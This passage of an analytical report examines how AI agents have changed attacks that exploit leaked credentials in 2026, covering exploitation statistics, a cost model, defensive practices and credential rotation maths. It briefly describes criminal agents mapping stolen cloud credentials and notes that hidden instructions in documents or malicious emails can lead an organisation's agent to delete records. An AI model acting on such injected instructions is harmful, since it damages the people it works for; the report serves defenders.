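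If the number of disclosed flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share of them, attacks still rise. With seven weeks of 2026 left, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, 54% more than the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) counted for all of 2025. Google, which uses a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the monthly averages as 18 and 10.5, a rise of about 70%, although its subtitle puts the rise at almost 100%.

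The 1.4% figure is also shaky. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, so the number of recorded flaws has grown partly for administrative reasons, which don't affect how many flaws attackers exploit. Dividing the 884 flaws added to the list in 2025 by the number published that year gives 1.8%, while VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Some of the listed flaws date from earlier years, which probably explains most of the difference.

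An older paper, *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, argued that mass attackers use few flaws because building an attack has a large fixed cost, so they put it off. It predicted that these attackers would use only one flaw per software version, prefer easy ones and be slow to take up new ones, and it found this pattern in a large set of recorded attacks. If AI is lowering the fixed cost, attackers should take up new flaws faster and be less selective.

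Attackers have become faster, but not clearly less selective. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery it attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping those who look for flaws more than those who exploit them. VulnCheck believes AI helped find most flaws, and the 1,061 are only the small part of these with a recorded AI credit.

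The steady share of flaws that attackers exploit is a good argument against expecting them to use everything they could. Most flaws affect few people or give an intruder little, and a flaw that nobody wanted in 2025 doesn't become valuable just because an attack on it is easier to write. The steady share is weaker evidence about leaked credentials, because a working key needs no attack code. For credentials, agents mostly reduce the work of reading, and there is no annual count of exploited credentials to compare with the one for flaws.

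### A range for the attacker's gain

The four invented cases suggest bounds on the gain for a criminal group that already used scripts. If agents only make examination cheaper, and every success still needs $500 of skilled work, the group's expected gain rises to about 1.25 times its earlier level. If agents also do the later work for almost nothing, it rises to about 3.5 times. A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore 1.25 to 3.5 times what scripts alone would bring. The true figure is more likely to be in the lower half, because competition takes some of the gain and no campaign has shown that agents make it much easier to collect the money. The 54% to 70% increases in exploited flaws also fall in the lower half, though they have other causes too and count flaws rather than income.

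The low end of the estimate is more reliable than the high end, which depends heavily on the number of small exposures. If the invented example had a million of them instead of 100,000, and nobody else competed for them, the gain would be almost 24 times the earlier level. A multiple makes little sense for people who couldn't have carried out an intrusion before, because they started near zero. The number of such people could matter more than the extra earnings of experienced groups. Google wrote in November 2026 that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents, so an estimate made in December may not hold for long.

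Attackers' own records would narrow the range most, because they could replace all the invented numbers with what a group spent on models, how many exposures its agents examined and how much it made from each victim. Investigators have already obtained the files of the Bissa, Talos and React2Keys operations, and the next set might include income. Police and insurers could also publish yearly figures on the sizes of the organisations that lose money to leaked credentials. If the share of small organisations among them rose quickly while the number of leaks grew slowly, that would point to the upper end of the range.

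Honeytokens could directly test whether agents are lowering the break-even value. Researchers could plant the same kind of working key in accounts that look like a bank, a dental practice and a hobby project, and repeat the experiment every few months. Strangers now mostly check a key and leave. If agents are lowering the break-even value, strangers should begin to explore the dental practice's account as thoroughly as the bank's. AI companies could supply the missing data on failed attacks by publishing how many attempted intrusions they see for each one that succeeds, although they can't see attackers who run downloaded models.

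## Which practices keep credentials and services from being exposed?

Agents have already cut c, the attacker's cost of examining an exposure, and defenders can do little about it. Defenders can lower p, the chance that an exposure is live and useful, or v, what the attacker earns from it, and they can raise e, the cost of using the access. A small change in p won't deter attackers. In the first invented example, agents cut the break-even value from $2,000 to $20, and a practice that halves p raises it only to $40. Halving p also halves the number of victims, but the search stays profitable. A practice that nearly eliminates one kind of exposure in an organisation does more, because the attacker finds almost nothing there, however little the search costs.

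### Blocking secrets before code is public

GitHub's push protection scans code as a programmer uploads it and refuses the upload if it finds a secret. The programmer sees the type and location of the secret, removes it, and uploads the code again. This lowers p because the secret never becomes public. In May 2023, GitHub offered push protection to anyone who wanted it (*Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories*, 2023), and it later switched the feature on by default.

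The best measurement of push protection's effect is Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The company searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories, collected by August 2025, and tested the credentials it found in July 2026. It estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which recognised kinds of credentials reach public code. However, 51.8% of the credentials that still worked were of kinds that push protection doesn't recognise. If recognised kinds made up half of all leaks before push protection existed, it now prevents about a quarter of all leaks.

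Just under 200,000 of the live credentials reached GitHub after the block became the default. That is about 37% of the total, although the summary of Arghire's article puts it at nearly half. Even 37% may be too high, because the snapshot records when somebody last changed a file, so an old key in a recently edited file would look like a new leak. The 51.8% is probably too low as a measure of what push protection misses, because Truffle Security counted only credentials it could test with the service that issued them, which leaves out passwords to companies' internal systems.

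Many of push protection's misses are deliberate. A false alarm stops somebody's work, so GitHub blocks only patterns that rarely cause false alarms. According to Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection*, users can ask to bypass a block if they give a reason. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* (2026) describes exemptions for accounts such as those that run automated builds. A repository's owner can also turn the protection off altogether, as the CISA contractor did.

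GitHub has been trying to catch secrets that have no fixed format. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026), published on 7 October, announced a model that reads the code around a possible secret. GitHub also extended the model to push protection, which can now block passwords too, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*. According to Ozturkler and Fu (2026) in *GitHub's model for secret detection*, the median scan, during which the programmer has to wait, takes 86% less time. They also report an 11.5% rise in "weighted acceptance", presumably a measure of how often users treat an alert as real. Neither figure measures how many leaks were prevented, and the model is too new to have affected Truffle Security's numbers.

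Since September, organisations can also refuse to merge a proposed change until somebody has dealt with every secret in it, as GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) explains. This comes too late to prevent exposure in a public repository, because anyone can read a proposed change as soon as it appears. It is more useful in private repositories, where it keeps keys from accumulating for a later intruder to find.

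Push protection is free for public projects and only occasionally interrupts their work, but companies pay to use it in their private repositories. It doesn't catch secrets that never pass through GitHub, such as those in chat messages, AI prompts and the scripts that websites send to browsers.

### Replacing stored secrets with proven identities

A program that stores no secret can't leak one. With workload identity, the platform running a program issues a signed statement identifying it. The service the program is connecting to checks the signature, compares the statement with a rule set by the service's owner, and issues a credential that expires within minutes or hours. Trusted publishing applies the same idea to package registries such as npm and PyPI, which accept new versions from a named build process in a named repository, so the developer doesn't need a permanent upload key.

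This brings p close to zero for one large class of exposure. In Microsoft's vault case, workload identity would have left no application secret for the agent to find. The FBI also reported in November that agents had used exposed cloud credentials to alter the systems that distribute iOS apps. In a second alert, dated 5 December, FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the bureau told organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that have narrow, task-specific permissions. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI in these alerts.)

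Workload identity shifts some of the risk to the rules that decide which programs get access. A rule that accepts any repository is as bad as a published key, and harder to notice because nothing has leaked. The FBI's November list of methods in ARTEX attacks includes abusing trust between the cloud accounts of different organisations and exploiting login systems that accept unsigned statements. An intruder on the machine can also request a token as the real program does, although the token soon expires.

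Nobody seems to have published figures on how many organisations use workload identity or trusted publishing, or how much of their software it covers. Indirect signs, such as the rising share of very old AWS keys and the many MCP servers that rely on fixed keys, suggest adoption is slow. Switching is mostly one-off work. An engineer has to set up the rules and change each program that expects a password in a settings file, and some old programs can't be changed. Afterwards the organisation saves the labour of storing and replacing the keys.

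### Least privilege

Least privilege lowers v, because a stolen credential gives access to less, and raises e, because an intruder has to find another way to reach anything valuable. In the earlier invented example, $500 of work per success made small organisations unprofitable to attack, so a practice that raises e can protect even people whose keys leak.

Agents make excess permissions more dangerous. The FBI found that ARTEX ran checks, each taking less than a second, to map what stolen Azure credentials could do. A person working by hand might overlook one excess permission among hundreds, but an agent probably won't.

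A short list of permissions also gives little protection if one of them lets its holder acquire others. Tracebit's agents began with limited permissions and still nearly always succeeded in the runs without traps. That isn't a controlled test of least privilege, because Tracebit didn't repeat the runs after closing the routes to further permissions. In December, the FBI followed the same reasoning when it told organisations to fix the exposures on a path to critical systems rather than work through a generic list of severity ratings.

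Least privilege takes more labour than any other practice here. Someone has to learn which permissions each account uses, and removing one by mistake may break a payroll run months later. The work has to be repeated as software changes, and large organisations do it worse than small ones. Some software also needs wide access to function, as ConnectWise's backup product did.

### Multi-factor login

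MFA lowers p for credentials that people use, and raises e for attackers who go on to trick someone out of the second proof.

The ConnectWise campaign is good evidence that MFA on staff accounts doesn't protect accounts that belong to software. *FBI ARTEX Alert* (Todd, 2026) reports that the attackers first tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, over 460 per account, and none that succeeded. The attackers then used stolen credentials for ConnectWise applications that customers had already approved, so no user had to sign in. The case doesn't prove that MFA works, because strong passwords may have been enough to defeat the guessing.

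The FortiGate campaign, which relied on weak passwords alone, is stronger evidence for MFA. No controlled study compares how similar organisations with and without MFA fared in the agent attacks of 2026.

According to a Citizen Portal summary that appears to be machine-written, FBI and Google officials advised against relying on text-message codes for MFA because criminals can take over a phone number. They preferred methods that a fake login page can't intercept, such as security keys. Even these fail if an intruder can phone the help desk and get a new login, as often happened in Mandiant's cloud cases. The added burden is modest, consisting of devices, some lost time at each login, and a reset procedure that is hard to talk one's way through.

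### Secure defaults

All of these practices work only if someone chooses them. A secure default is a safe setting that the supplier switches on for everyone, so it also protects customers who never look at their settings. It lowers p across the population, including the small organisations that agents have made worth attacking.

Push protection seems to be the only secure default in this field whose effect anyone has measured, and Truffle Security's estimate suggests that it prevents many leaks. Defaults can also put customers at risk. Azure AI enables permanent keys by default, and almost nobody in Datadog's data had switched them off. If those customers would also leave a safe setting unchanged, Microsoft could remove most of these keys by changing one default.

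Much of the burden of stricter defaults falls on the supplier, because a stricter setting can break systems that customers built years ago. Suppliers are therefore often reluctant to change existing accounts, which leaves the oldest accounts with the weakest settings. As a result, defaults mostly prevent new mistakes. Push protection, for example, did nothing about the half million working credentials that were already public.

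### Removing unused accounts, keys and services

Deleting an unused key reduces p to zero for that key and loses nothing. Old exposures make up much of what attackers can find. Half of the live credentials Truffle Security found had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. Midnight Blizzard's break-in at Microsoft and the 2025 intrusion that used AWS keys from an old password-manager theft both relied on access that the owner could have removed earlier.

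The NCSC wrote in November that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI similarly said that ARTEX does especially well against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old applications and tools that one department built for itself. It advised organisations to list everything they have on the internet, take down what they don't need, and allow access to administration pages only from trusted networks.

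It is hard to tell which credentials are unused. A key may be used only for a yearly report, and the person who knew that may have left. An organisation can disable the key for a while and delete it if nothing breaks. This is slow but cheap, and it needs no new technology.

### Secrets and an organisation's own AI agents

An organisation's own agents also need credentials, and users often paste keys into the conversation. A key may then remain in the chat history, the logs and the agent's stored memory, and thieves may steal it from the company that runs the model, as they did with the keys Dragos planted.

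Kenney and colleagues, who work for the AI company Corvic, tested a design that keeps keys away from the model. The organisation stores its keys in a vault and gives the agent only a list of names for the services it may use. When the agent asks to use a service, software outside its control adds the key, sends the request to an address fixed in advance, and returns the answer to the agent.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran one experiment in which the agent could use GitHub and another in which it could use FRED, an economic database run by a US Federal Reserve bank. All 16 checks gave the results the researchers had specified beforehand. The agent's code made an authenticated request to GitHub without containing a key, and a search of the places where programs usually keep credentials found none. Responses from three websites that return whatever they receive showed that the vault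 had not sent them a key. A request to OpenAI, for which the agent had no key, failed because it was not authenticated.

FRED rejected one call, apparently not among the 16, because the vault had put the key in the wrong part of the request. No secret leaked, but a user who needed the data might well have pasted the key into the chat to get past the problem.

Corvic was testing its own product, and the test covered only two services on one day. Corvic did not repeat the checks to see how results vary, examine the vault's encryption, or try to trick the agent with hostile instructions. The test supports the narrow claim that this design can keep a key out of a model's view.

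The researchers also gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, before and after adding the vault. These scores are their own judgements, but the limits they imply for the vault are sensible.

| Threat | Before | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Hidden instructions in a document mislead the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The agent's connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

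An agent that can't see a key can still misuse it. If a malicious email gets the agent to delete records, the vault will add a valid key to that request too. The FBI therefore advised that internal AI systems that read outside material, such as emails or invoices, should not be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval. The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, the US and New Zealand also warned about agents with overly broad access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

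A vault also puts many secrets behind a single point of access, and in Microsoft's case the key to the vault was on GitHub. Hugging Face disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its customers had stored there. A vault is safest when access to it relies on workload identity instead of a stored key.

### What officials advised in 2026

British and American officials largely recommend the same practices but emphasise different ones. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists the weaknesses that the NCSC named in November: credentials in code repositories, mistakes in the files that set up cloud systems, default passwords, services without logins, and weak APIs. The agency advised organisations to fix these, especially identity and access settings, and to limit how many requests one account can make. On 1 December, after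 the Zero Energy results, it told organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

The FBI's 90-day Countershift campaign, which began on 30 November, covers stolen software credentials and the risks of connecting AI tools to sensitive systems (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). In November 2025, CISA and the FBI recommended more traditional measures in response to the Akira ransomware group, including regular backups, MFA and fixing flaws that attackers were known to exploit, according to ExecutiveGov. That advice is still sound, but it would not have stopped an intruder with a working application secret.

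### Would good practice stop nearly all attacks?

The NCSC's claim that good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen depends on a broad set of measures. The full sentence, quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), also includes zero trust, in which systems check every request, even from inside the network, and "the diligent application of technical controls". An organisation that did all of this would be among the best defended anywhere, so the claim is close to true by definition.

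It does hold up against most of the 2026 campaigns, where the owners could have closed the opening themselves. The exception is ConnectWise, where tighter permissions might have reduced the damage to customers, but only the supplier could have prevented the theft of its credentials.

Organisations that don't follow good practice mostly fail to do so for reasons of money and responsibility. Johnson reports that the NCSC and other experts blame decades of technical debt, meaning old systems that owners have put off repairing or replacing. Some of these systems can't support MFA or short-lived credentials, and replacing one may cost far more than a year of security software. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment. That criticism is fair for organisations that could have paid, but less fair for a five-person firm running the only software it can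 afford.

Unclear ownership may be the easiest of these to fix. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told Todd that when a team writes a password into its own code, "no vendor ships a patch for it". He recommended naming an owner for every application reachable from the internet. Naming an owner takes almost no effort, although the owner then needs time to do the work.

Good practice also has to be nearly complete. If an organisation secures 99% of 1,000 accounts, ten remain open. A person trying a few accounts would probably miss them, but an agent that tries all 1,000 will find them. The NCSC's statement describes attacks by the tools criminals used this autumn, often with cheap models. A stronger model such as GPT-6 Astra can break into even a hardened network like Zero Energy. Good practice would probably stop most of today's attacks, but it may not stop an attacker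 who gets a model that strong without its safeguards.

### A ranking for an ordinary organisation

The practices below are ranked by how completely they close a route that attackers used in 2026, what they cost, and whether they keep working without attention. Only push protection's effect has been measured, so most of the ranking is based on incidents and reasoning.

| Rank | Practice | What it changes | Main cost |
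|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MFA on every login page that must stay on the internet | Lowers p, raises e | Devices and a strict reset procedure |
| 2 | Removing unused accounts, keys and services | Lowers p | Finding out what is unused |
| 3 | Workload identity, starting with the most powerful software accounts | Lowers p | Engineering work, once per program |
| 4 | Least privilege | Lowers v, raises e | Continuous staff time |
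| 5 | Push protection | Lowers p | Occasional interruptions, and fees for private code |
| 6 | A vault for AI agents | Lowers p | Setting up each connection |

Push protection ranks fifth because most public projects already have it and it misses about half of the live credentials on GitHub. Any organisation that has switched it off should switch it back on today, because it is the quickest step on the list. The vault ranks last because few organisations have agents with access to important systems. Those that do should move it up to third.

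The order of workload identity and least privilege is the most debatable. Workload identity removes the stored key, whereas least privilege only limits what a thief can do with it. But an organisation can often limit what a supplier's software can access, even though it can't decide how the supplier stores its credentials. A company that has given many outside applications access to its data should therefore put least privilege ahead of workload identity.

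Secure defaults are not in the table because suppliers choose them. For a cloud company or a code-hosting site, they would rank first, because one change protects thousands of customers who would not have made it themselves.

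## Does rotating credentials help if they are abused within minutes?

Owners can retire a credential in three ways. Scheduled rotation replaces it at fixed intervals, often every 30, 90 or 120 days, whether or not anyone suspects a leak. Revocation cancels it after somebody notices a leak. With automatic expiry, the issuing service stops accepting it after minutes or hours, without anyone having to decide. Much of the disagreement about whether rotation works arises because people use the word for both scheduled and emergency replacement.

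### The chance that somebody tries it first

Suppose a credential has a total lifetime D and leaks at a random moment within it. Suppose also that strangers are equally likely to try it at any time after the leak, and that the mean time to first use is m. The chance that nobody has tried it after a time t is then e^(−t/m). When it leaks, the credential may have anything from zero to D left to live. Averaging over these possibilities gives the chance that somebody tries it before it ends:

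1 − (m/D)(1 − e^(−D/m))

In Cybenari's honeytoken test, m was 6.9 days for Docker Hub and 127 seconds for GitHub. With 90-day rotation on Docker Hub, m/D is about 0.077 and the exponential term is almost zero, so the chance of abuse before rotation is about 92%.

| Where it leaks | Lifetime | Chance that somebody tries it in time | Average time left to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub (m = 6.9 days) | 90 days | 92% | 39 days |
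| Docker Hub | 1 day | 7% | 34 minutes |
| GitHub (m = 127 seconds) | 90 days | more than 99.9% | 45 days |
| GitHub | 1 hour | 96% | 28 minutes |

The last column is D/2 minus the product of m and the chance of a first use, with leaks that nobody tries in time counted as zero. In the 7% of cases where a thief uses a credential rotated daily and leaked on Docker Hub before it expires, he has about eight hours of access.

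Each value of m is the fastest observation from a single key, so it is only an illustration. Real averages are probably longer, since strangers never touched many of the keys in larger experiments. With the 17-minute average Entro reported, a one-hour credential would have a 72% chance of a first use instead of 96%.

The formula also assumes that the credential leaks while it still works. A one-hour token saved in a log or a software image has usually expired before anyone publishes the file, so the formula overstates the risk for short-lived credentials.

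Rotation prevents first use only if the interval is short compared with m. Even monthly rotation leaves a 77% chance of first use on Docker Hub. On GitHub, a credential would have to expire within about 27 seconds to cut the chance to 10%, which is too short for most programs to finish their work.

### What expiry does limit

Short expiry mainly limits how long a thief keeps access. On GitHub, shortening a credential's lifetime from 90 days to one hour barely changes the chance that a thief uses it at all, but cuts the thief's average access from 45 days to 28 minutes.

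How much short-lived credentials help depends on what the thief wants. Mining cryptocurrency and running AI models on a victim's account take time, and a key that expires within the hour is hard to sell. In Permiso's experiment, heavy use began almost six weeks after the leak, long after any short-lived credential would have expired. Copying data is much quicker. The agent in Microsoft's vault case needed only five minutes, so 28 minutes would have been enough.

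Expiry is also little help if the intruder has already gained another way in, for example by creating a new account or stealing other credentials. Nor can it undo damage already done with the credential. *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how attackers replaced software images belonging to the security company Checkmarx in the spring of 2026. An automatic update tool at Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, fetched one of the malicious images, and the attackers obtained a short-lived token for trusted publishing. They used it to hijack a Bitwarden package, which users downloaded 334 times in 93 minutes.

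The attackers got into Checkmarx's image store with ordinary long-lived credentials, which still worked 30 days after the company's first clean-up. Revoking them during that clean-up would have stopped this part of the attack.

### Clutch Security's argument and the replies

In its honeytoken tests, Clutch Security rotated some keys every hour and leaked each replacement. Attackers abused these keys at the same rate as the others, according to the firm's press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Clutch concluded that traditional rotation "solves nothing", Help Net Security reported. The firm argues that rotation gives companies a false sense of security and recommends switching to short-lived identities, advice that fits the products it sells.

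Clutch's result matches the formula's prediction for GitHub, where attackers have a 96% chance of using even a key that is rotated hourly. But the test was unusual because Clutch published every new key. After an ordinary leak, the replacement stays private, so rotation locks the attacker out. Clutch measured whether attackers get in, but rotation mostly affects how long they can stay.

Clutch also cites the US standards body NIST, which advises against changing passwords periodically without evidence of compromise. That advice is mainly about passwords that people choose and remember. People who must change a password often pick a slight variation of the old one, but a program can use a new random key each time. NIST's exception for evidence of compromise also supports changing a credential once it has leaked.

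Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* says rotation "is the only remediation that works". Rotation here means emergency replacement, in which the owner cancels the exposed key, creates a new one and updates the systems that use it. Clutch agrees with that, though the two seem to conflict, and has published a free tool that disables AWS keys as soon as Amazon flags them. *The Importance of Secret Rotation in Ensuring Security and Compliance*, from another vendor, Oasis Security, gives the example of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that made rotating every exposed credential its priority when it learned that its supplier Okta had been compromised.

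Scheduled rotation is harder to justify as a response to fast thieves, but unlike emergency replacement, it also ends leaks that nobody has noticed. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports an August 2026 retest of 10,616 AWS keys that had surfaced in public since August 2022 and had worked when the company first found them. About 88% still worked. Researchers could get the exact age of 2,903 of the live keys from Amazon's systems, and the median was five years. Only 25 of these were less than a month old, so a 30-day rotation schedule would have disabled the other 99%.

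Truffle Security adds that only 13.7% of these keys had a newer one beside them, which shows how many old leaks remain for cheap agents to go through. The figure doesn't measure how rarely owners rotate keys in general, because the live keys exclude any that owners had replaced and disabled. Scheduled rotation therefore does little against a bot watching GitHub for new leaks, but it helps a lot against an agent searching for old ones.

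The usual rotation intervals come more from compliance rules than from measurements of attackers. The security company Trend Micro tells customers to rotate access keys every month, though its automatic check is called *Access Keys Rotated 90 Days*. Rotating at either interval disables keys that leaked long ago, but would not stop a thief who searches for leaked keys every day.

### What providers do without the owner

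The company that issued a credential can often act faster than its owner. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains that when GitHub finds a partner company's key in public code, public npm packages, or places such as comments and wikis, it alerts the company directly. The company checks the key, then decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the customer. If a service requires a pair of credentials, GitHub sends an alert only when both are in the same file. This reduces false alarms, but the programme doesn't protect projects that keep the two in separate files.

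Under the terms that GitHub (2026) put into force in March, a partner must acknowledge each alert about a leaked key within 15 seconds. GitHub may suspend a partner that repeatedly fails to do so and doesn't fix the problem. The partner may then revoke the key, restrict it or notify its owner, but the terms set no deadline for any of these. Partners also don't have to tell GitHub what they did, so GitHub may not know how many alerts lead to revocation.

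Some issuers revoke leaked credentials immediately. Buildkite, whose software builds and tests code, automatically revokes any of its tokens that GitHub reports finding in a public repository, then tells the owner. Google Cloud has disabled leaked service account keys by default since June 2024, though customers can opt out. It acknowledged in its notice to customers that disabling keys "could be disruptive to your organization".

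AWS restricts leaked keys but does not disable them, which it says lowers the risk without disrupting customers' production systems. It then opens a support case, emails the account's security contact and posts a notice on the customer's dashboard. AWS says the restrictions target fraud that runs up charges and do not affect existing resources. They would have stopped the mining attack that Unit 42 studied.

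Amazon's restrictions don't make a leaked key safe. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their Amazon bills, argued that an intruder with a restricted key could still do lasting damage. The Next Web pointed out that this was one expert's reading of the published rules, not a demonstrated attack. Tests from 2023 and 2024 are not a reliable guide to the current restrictions, which Amazon last revised in March 2026.

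A larger weakness is that the restrictions can become permanent. Truffle Security found restrictions on 929 of the 7,590 live user keys it examined, or 12%. The true share may be much higher, because it could read the permission lists of only 1,157 users. Of the 929 keys, 112 had a version of the restrictions that Amazon stopped applying in 2023, so Amazon had flagged them at least three years earlier and they still worked. Amazon could solve this by restricting a key immediately, as it does now, and disabling it if the owner hasn't responded after a month, which would give the owner a fair chance to prepare.

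Revocation itself can be slow. Joe Leon of Aikido Security deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. Some of Google's servers rejected the keys within seconds, while others accepted them for up to 23 minutes (Leon 2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*). The median over ten trials was about 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. Google first declined to change this, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Aikido advised treating deletion as taking half an hour and watching for use of the key in the meantime (TechRadar, *You have no way to revoke it faster*). An agent as fast as the one in the vault case could finish its attack within that time.

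### Why leaked credentials stay live

Most owners who are told about a leaked credential do nothing. In the autumn of 2025, Truffle Security scanned the code sites GitLab and Bitbucket, found more than 22,000 live secrets and notified users and issuers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. In 63.7% of cases the developer had not tried to fix the leak. The others had mostly tried something that left the credential live, such as replacing it in the current file while the old version stayed in the project's history. A few made their repository private or deleted it, after which the owner may no longer be able to see which key to cancel.

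The Hacker News' *The persistence problem* (2025) gives GitGuardian's explanation for such results, that organisations don't know about the leak or lack the means or urgency to fix it. Not knowing appears to be more common. Of the 53 website owners who acknowledged a warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had been unaware of the exposure. Ignorance is probably even more common among owners who didn't reply, since those who did were willing to read and answer a stranger's email about security.

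Warnings often don't reach the right person. adamj.eu's *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (2019) describes a case from that year in which a programming workshop participant accidentally published the teacher's key. Amazon phoned within minutes, but the teacher was in a conference talk and didn't answer. GitGuardian sent its nine emails about Private-CISA to the contractor, but the agency was the one that needed to act.

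A company may also be unable to tell whether a key is its own. A cloud key in an employee's personal repository may open only the employee's own account, as GitGuardian points out, while a stranger's repository may contain a key to one of the company's internal systems. According to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (July 2026), its monitoring links a leak to a company if a member of the company's GitHub account made the change or if the author's email address uses one of the company's domains. Neither check would catch a contractor who uses a private account and a private email address.

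Owners who know about a leak often fear that revoking the credential will break something. Doppler's *Why "Just rotate the secret" is easier said than done* (2025) lists manual work, downtime and complexity as the main obstacles. Doppler sells tools for managing secrets, but the fear is reasonable. According to HashiCorp's *The top 5 sources of secret sprawl and how attackers exploit them*, teams copy the same secret into settings, scripts and logs over time, which makes replacing it slow and risky. If several applications share one secret, changing it for one can break the others.

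Demir and colleagues found that both the 50,000 most popular websites and those ranked below 500,000 revoked their keys significantly less often than the sites in between. The researchers suggest that the most popular sites use the same key in more places, while the smallest lack the staff or skill to replace theirs.

Responsibility can be divided even within one company. The developer who leaked a key may not have permission to revoke it, and the security team has to persuade engineers to take on the extra work. One website owner told Demir and colleagues that the company had known about its exposed key, "though it regrettably remained unaddressed".

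Some owners have little to lose, such as a person who abandoned an experiment years ago and has no reason to clean it up. Truffle Security could read the spending of some of the accounts behind the leaked AWS keys, and the median account had spent three cents in July 2026. But 50 of the accounts had spent more than $1,000 that month, and 768 of the live keys gave full control of a company's account. Their owners would presumably have acted if they had understood what the keys gave access to.

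### What speeds repair

Early warnings help most. In an earlier study at Truffle Security, described in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon followed 10,000 secrets from public GitHub repositories for a month. After 31 days, 74% still worked, though "never" in the title is too strong because some owners may have revoked theirs later. Owners who revoked a secret mostly did so in the first three days. After that, an owner has probably moved on to other work and may no longer remember which programs use the key.

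The kind of warning seems to matter too. In the study by Demir and colleagues, 44% of the keys that worked at the start had stopped working after 172 days, compared with about 19% after six months in Truffle Security's study of GitLab and Bitbucket. Demir's team emailed several addresses per site, included part of the key as proof, suggested what to do and sent a reminder after a week. But their keys came from live websites whose organisations were still operating, while many of the code repositories were probably abandoned, so the emails probably don't explain the whole difference.

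Revocation also depends on the service that issued the key. Website owners revoked 55% of their AWS keys within two weeks of the warning, but only one key each for the messaging service Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. Truffle Security found that owners were about four times as likely to revoke an AWS key leaked on GitHub as one leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket, which it attributes to GitHub's alerts to issuers. This compares different groups of users and isn't an experiment, but it's the best evidence that automatic alerts lead to repair.

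AI may make it faster to work out who owns a leaked key. GitGuardian now has two AI agents assess each public leak and explain why they link it to a customer. One customer reported a tenfold gain in productivity. The assessment arrives within a day, which is soon enough to get the owner's attention but far too late to prevent the first use of a key leaked on GitHub.

### Automated rotation and the risk of outages

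In a sponsored Help Net Security article, GitGuardian argues for automating rotation because AI agents now exploit secrets faster than teams can revoke them. For GitHub, the honeytoken experiments don't support its claim that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. But agents have shortened the time between first use and real damage, which is still a good reason to automate rotation.

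If a credential is always revoked a fixed time R after it leaks, the chance that somebody has already tried it is 1 − e^(−R/m), where m is the mean time to the first attempt. With m at 127 seconds, that chance is 9% for a delay of 12 seconds, 61% for two minutes and practically 100% for an hour. Truffle Security demonstrated a 12-second delay, faster than any person could manage, with a program that scanned new code on GitHub and revoked any GitHub token it confirmed as live. The demonstration covered only GitHub tokens, which programs can revoke, and many services offer nothing similar.

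The main risk is that automation cancels a key that a working system needs. Companies disagree about whether to replace an exposed key before cancelling it. When GitHub began letting users report its own tokens for revocation, its *Secret scanning* (2024) advised them to consider replacing the token first so that nothing would break. Truffle Security recommends cancelling the key immediately and accepting the disruption. That is the right choice for a key in public code, because an hour spent preparing the replacement gives thieves nearly the same chance as doing nothing. Replacing the key first makes more sense when it was found in a private repository, where few people could have seen it.

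In scheduled rotation, an overlap period, when the old and new credentials both work while programs switch over, is a sensible way to avoid outages. But NHIMG, a group that publishes guidance on software accounts, warns that the old credential stays live throughout, so after a leak the overlap only extends the thief's access.

There seem to be no good public figures on how many outages automatic revocation has caused, so each organisation has to weigh the risk for itself. It can lower that risk by keeping each secret in one place that its programs read from, and by giving each application its own credential. Routine rotation also helps, even though it rarely happens before a thief uses a leaked key. A company that replaces a key every month already knows which programs depend on it, so it can cancel the key in an emergency without guessing what will break.

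## Can defenders detect and stop an intrusion that lasts minutes?

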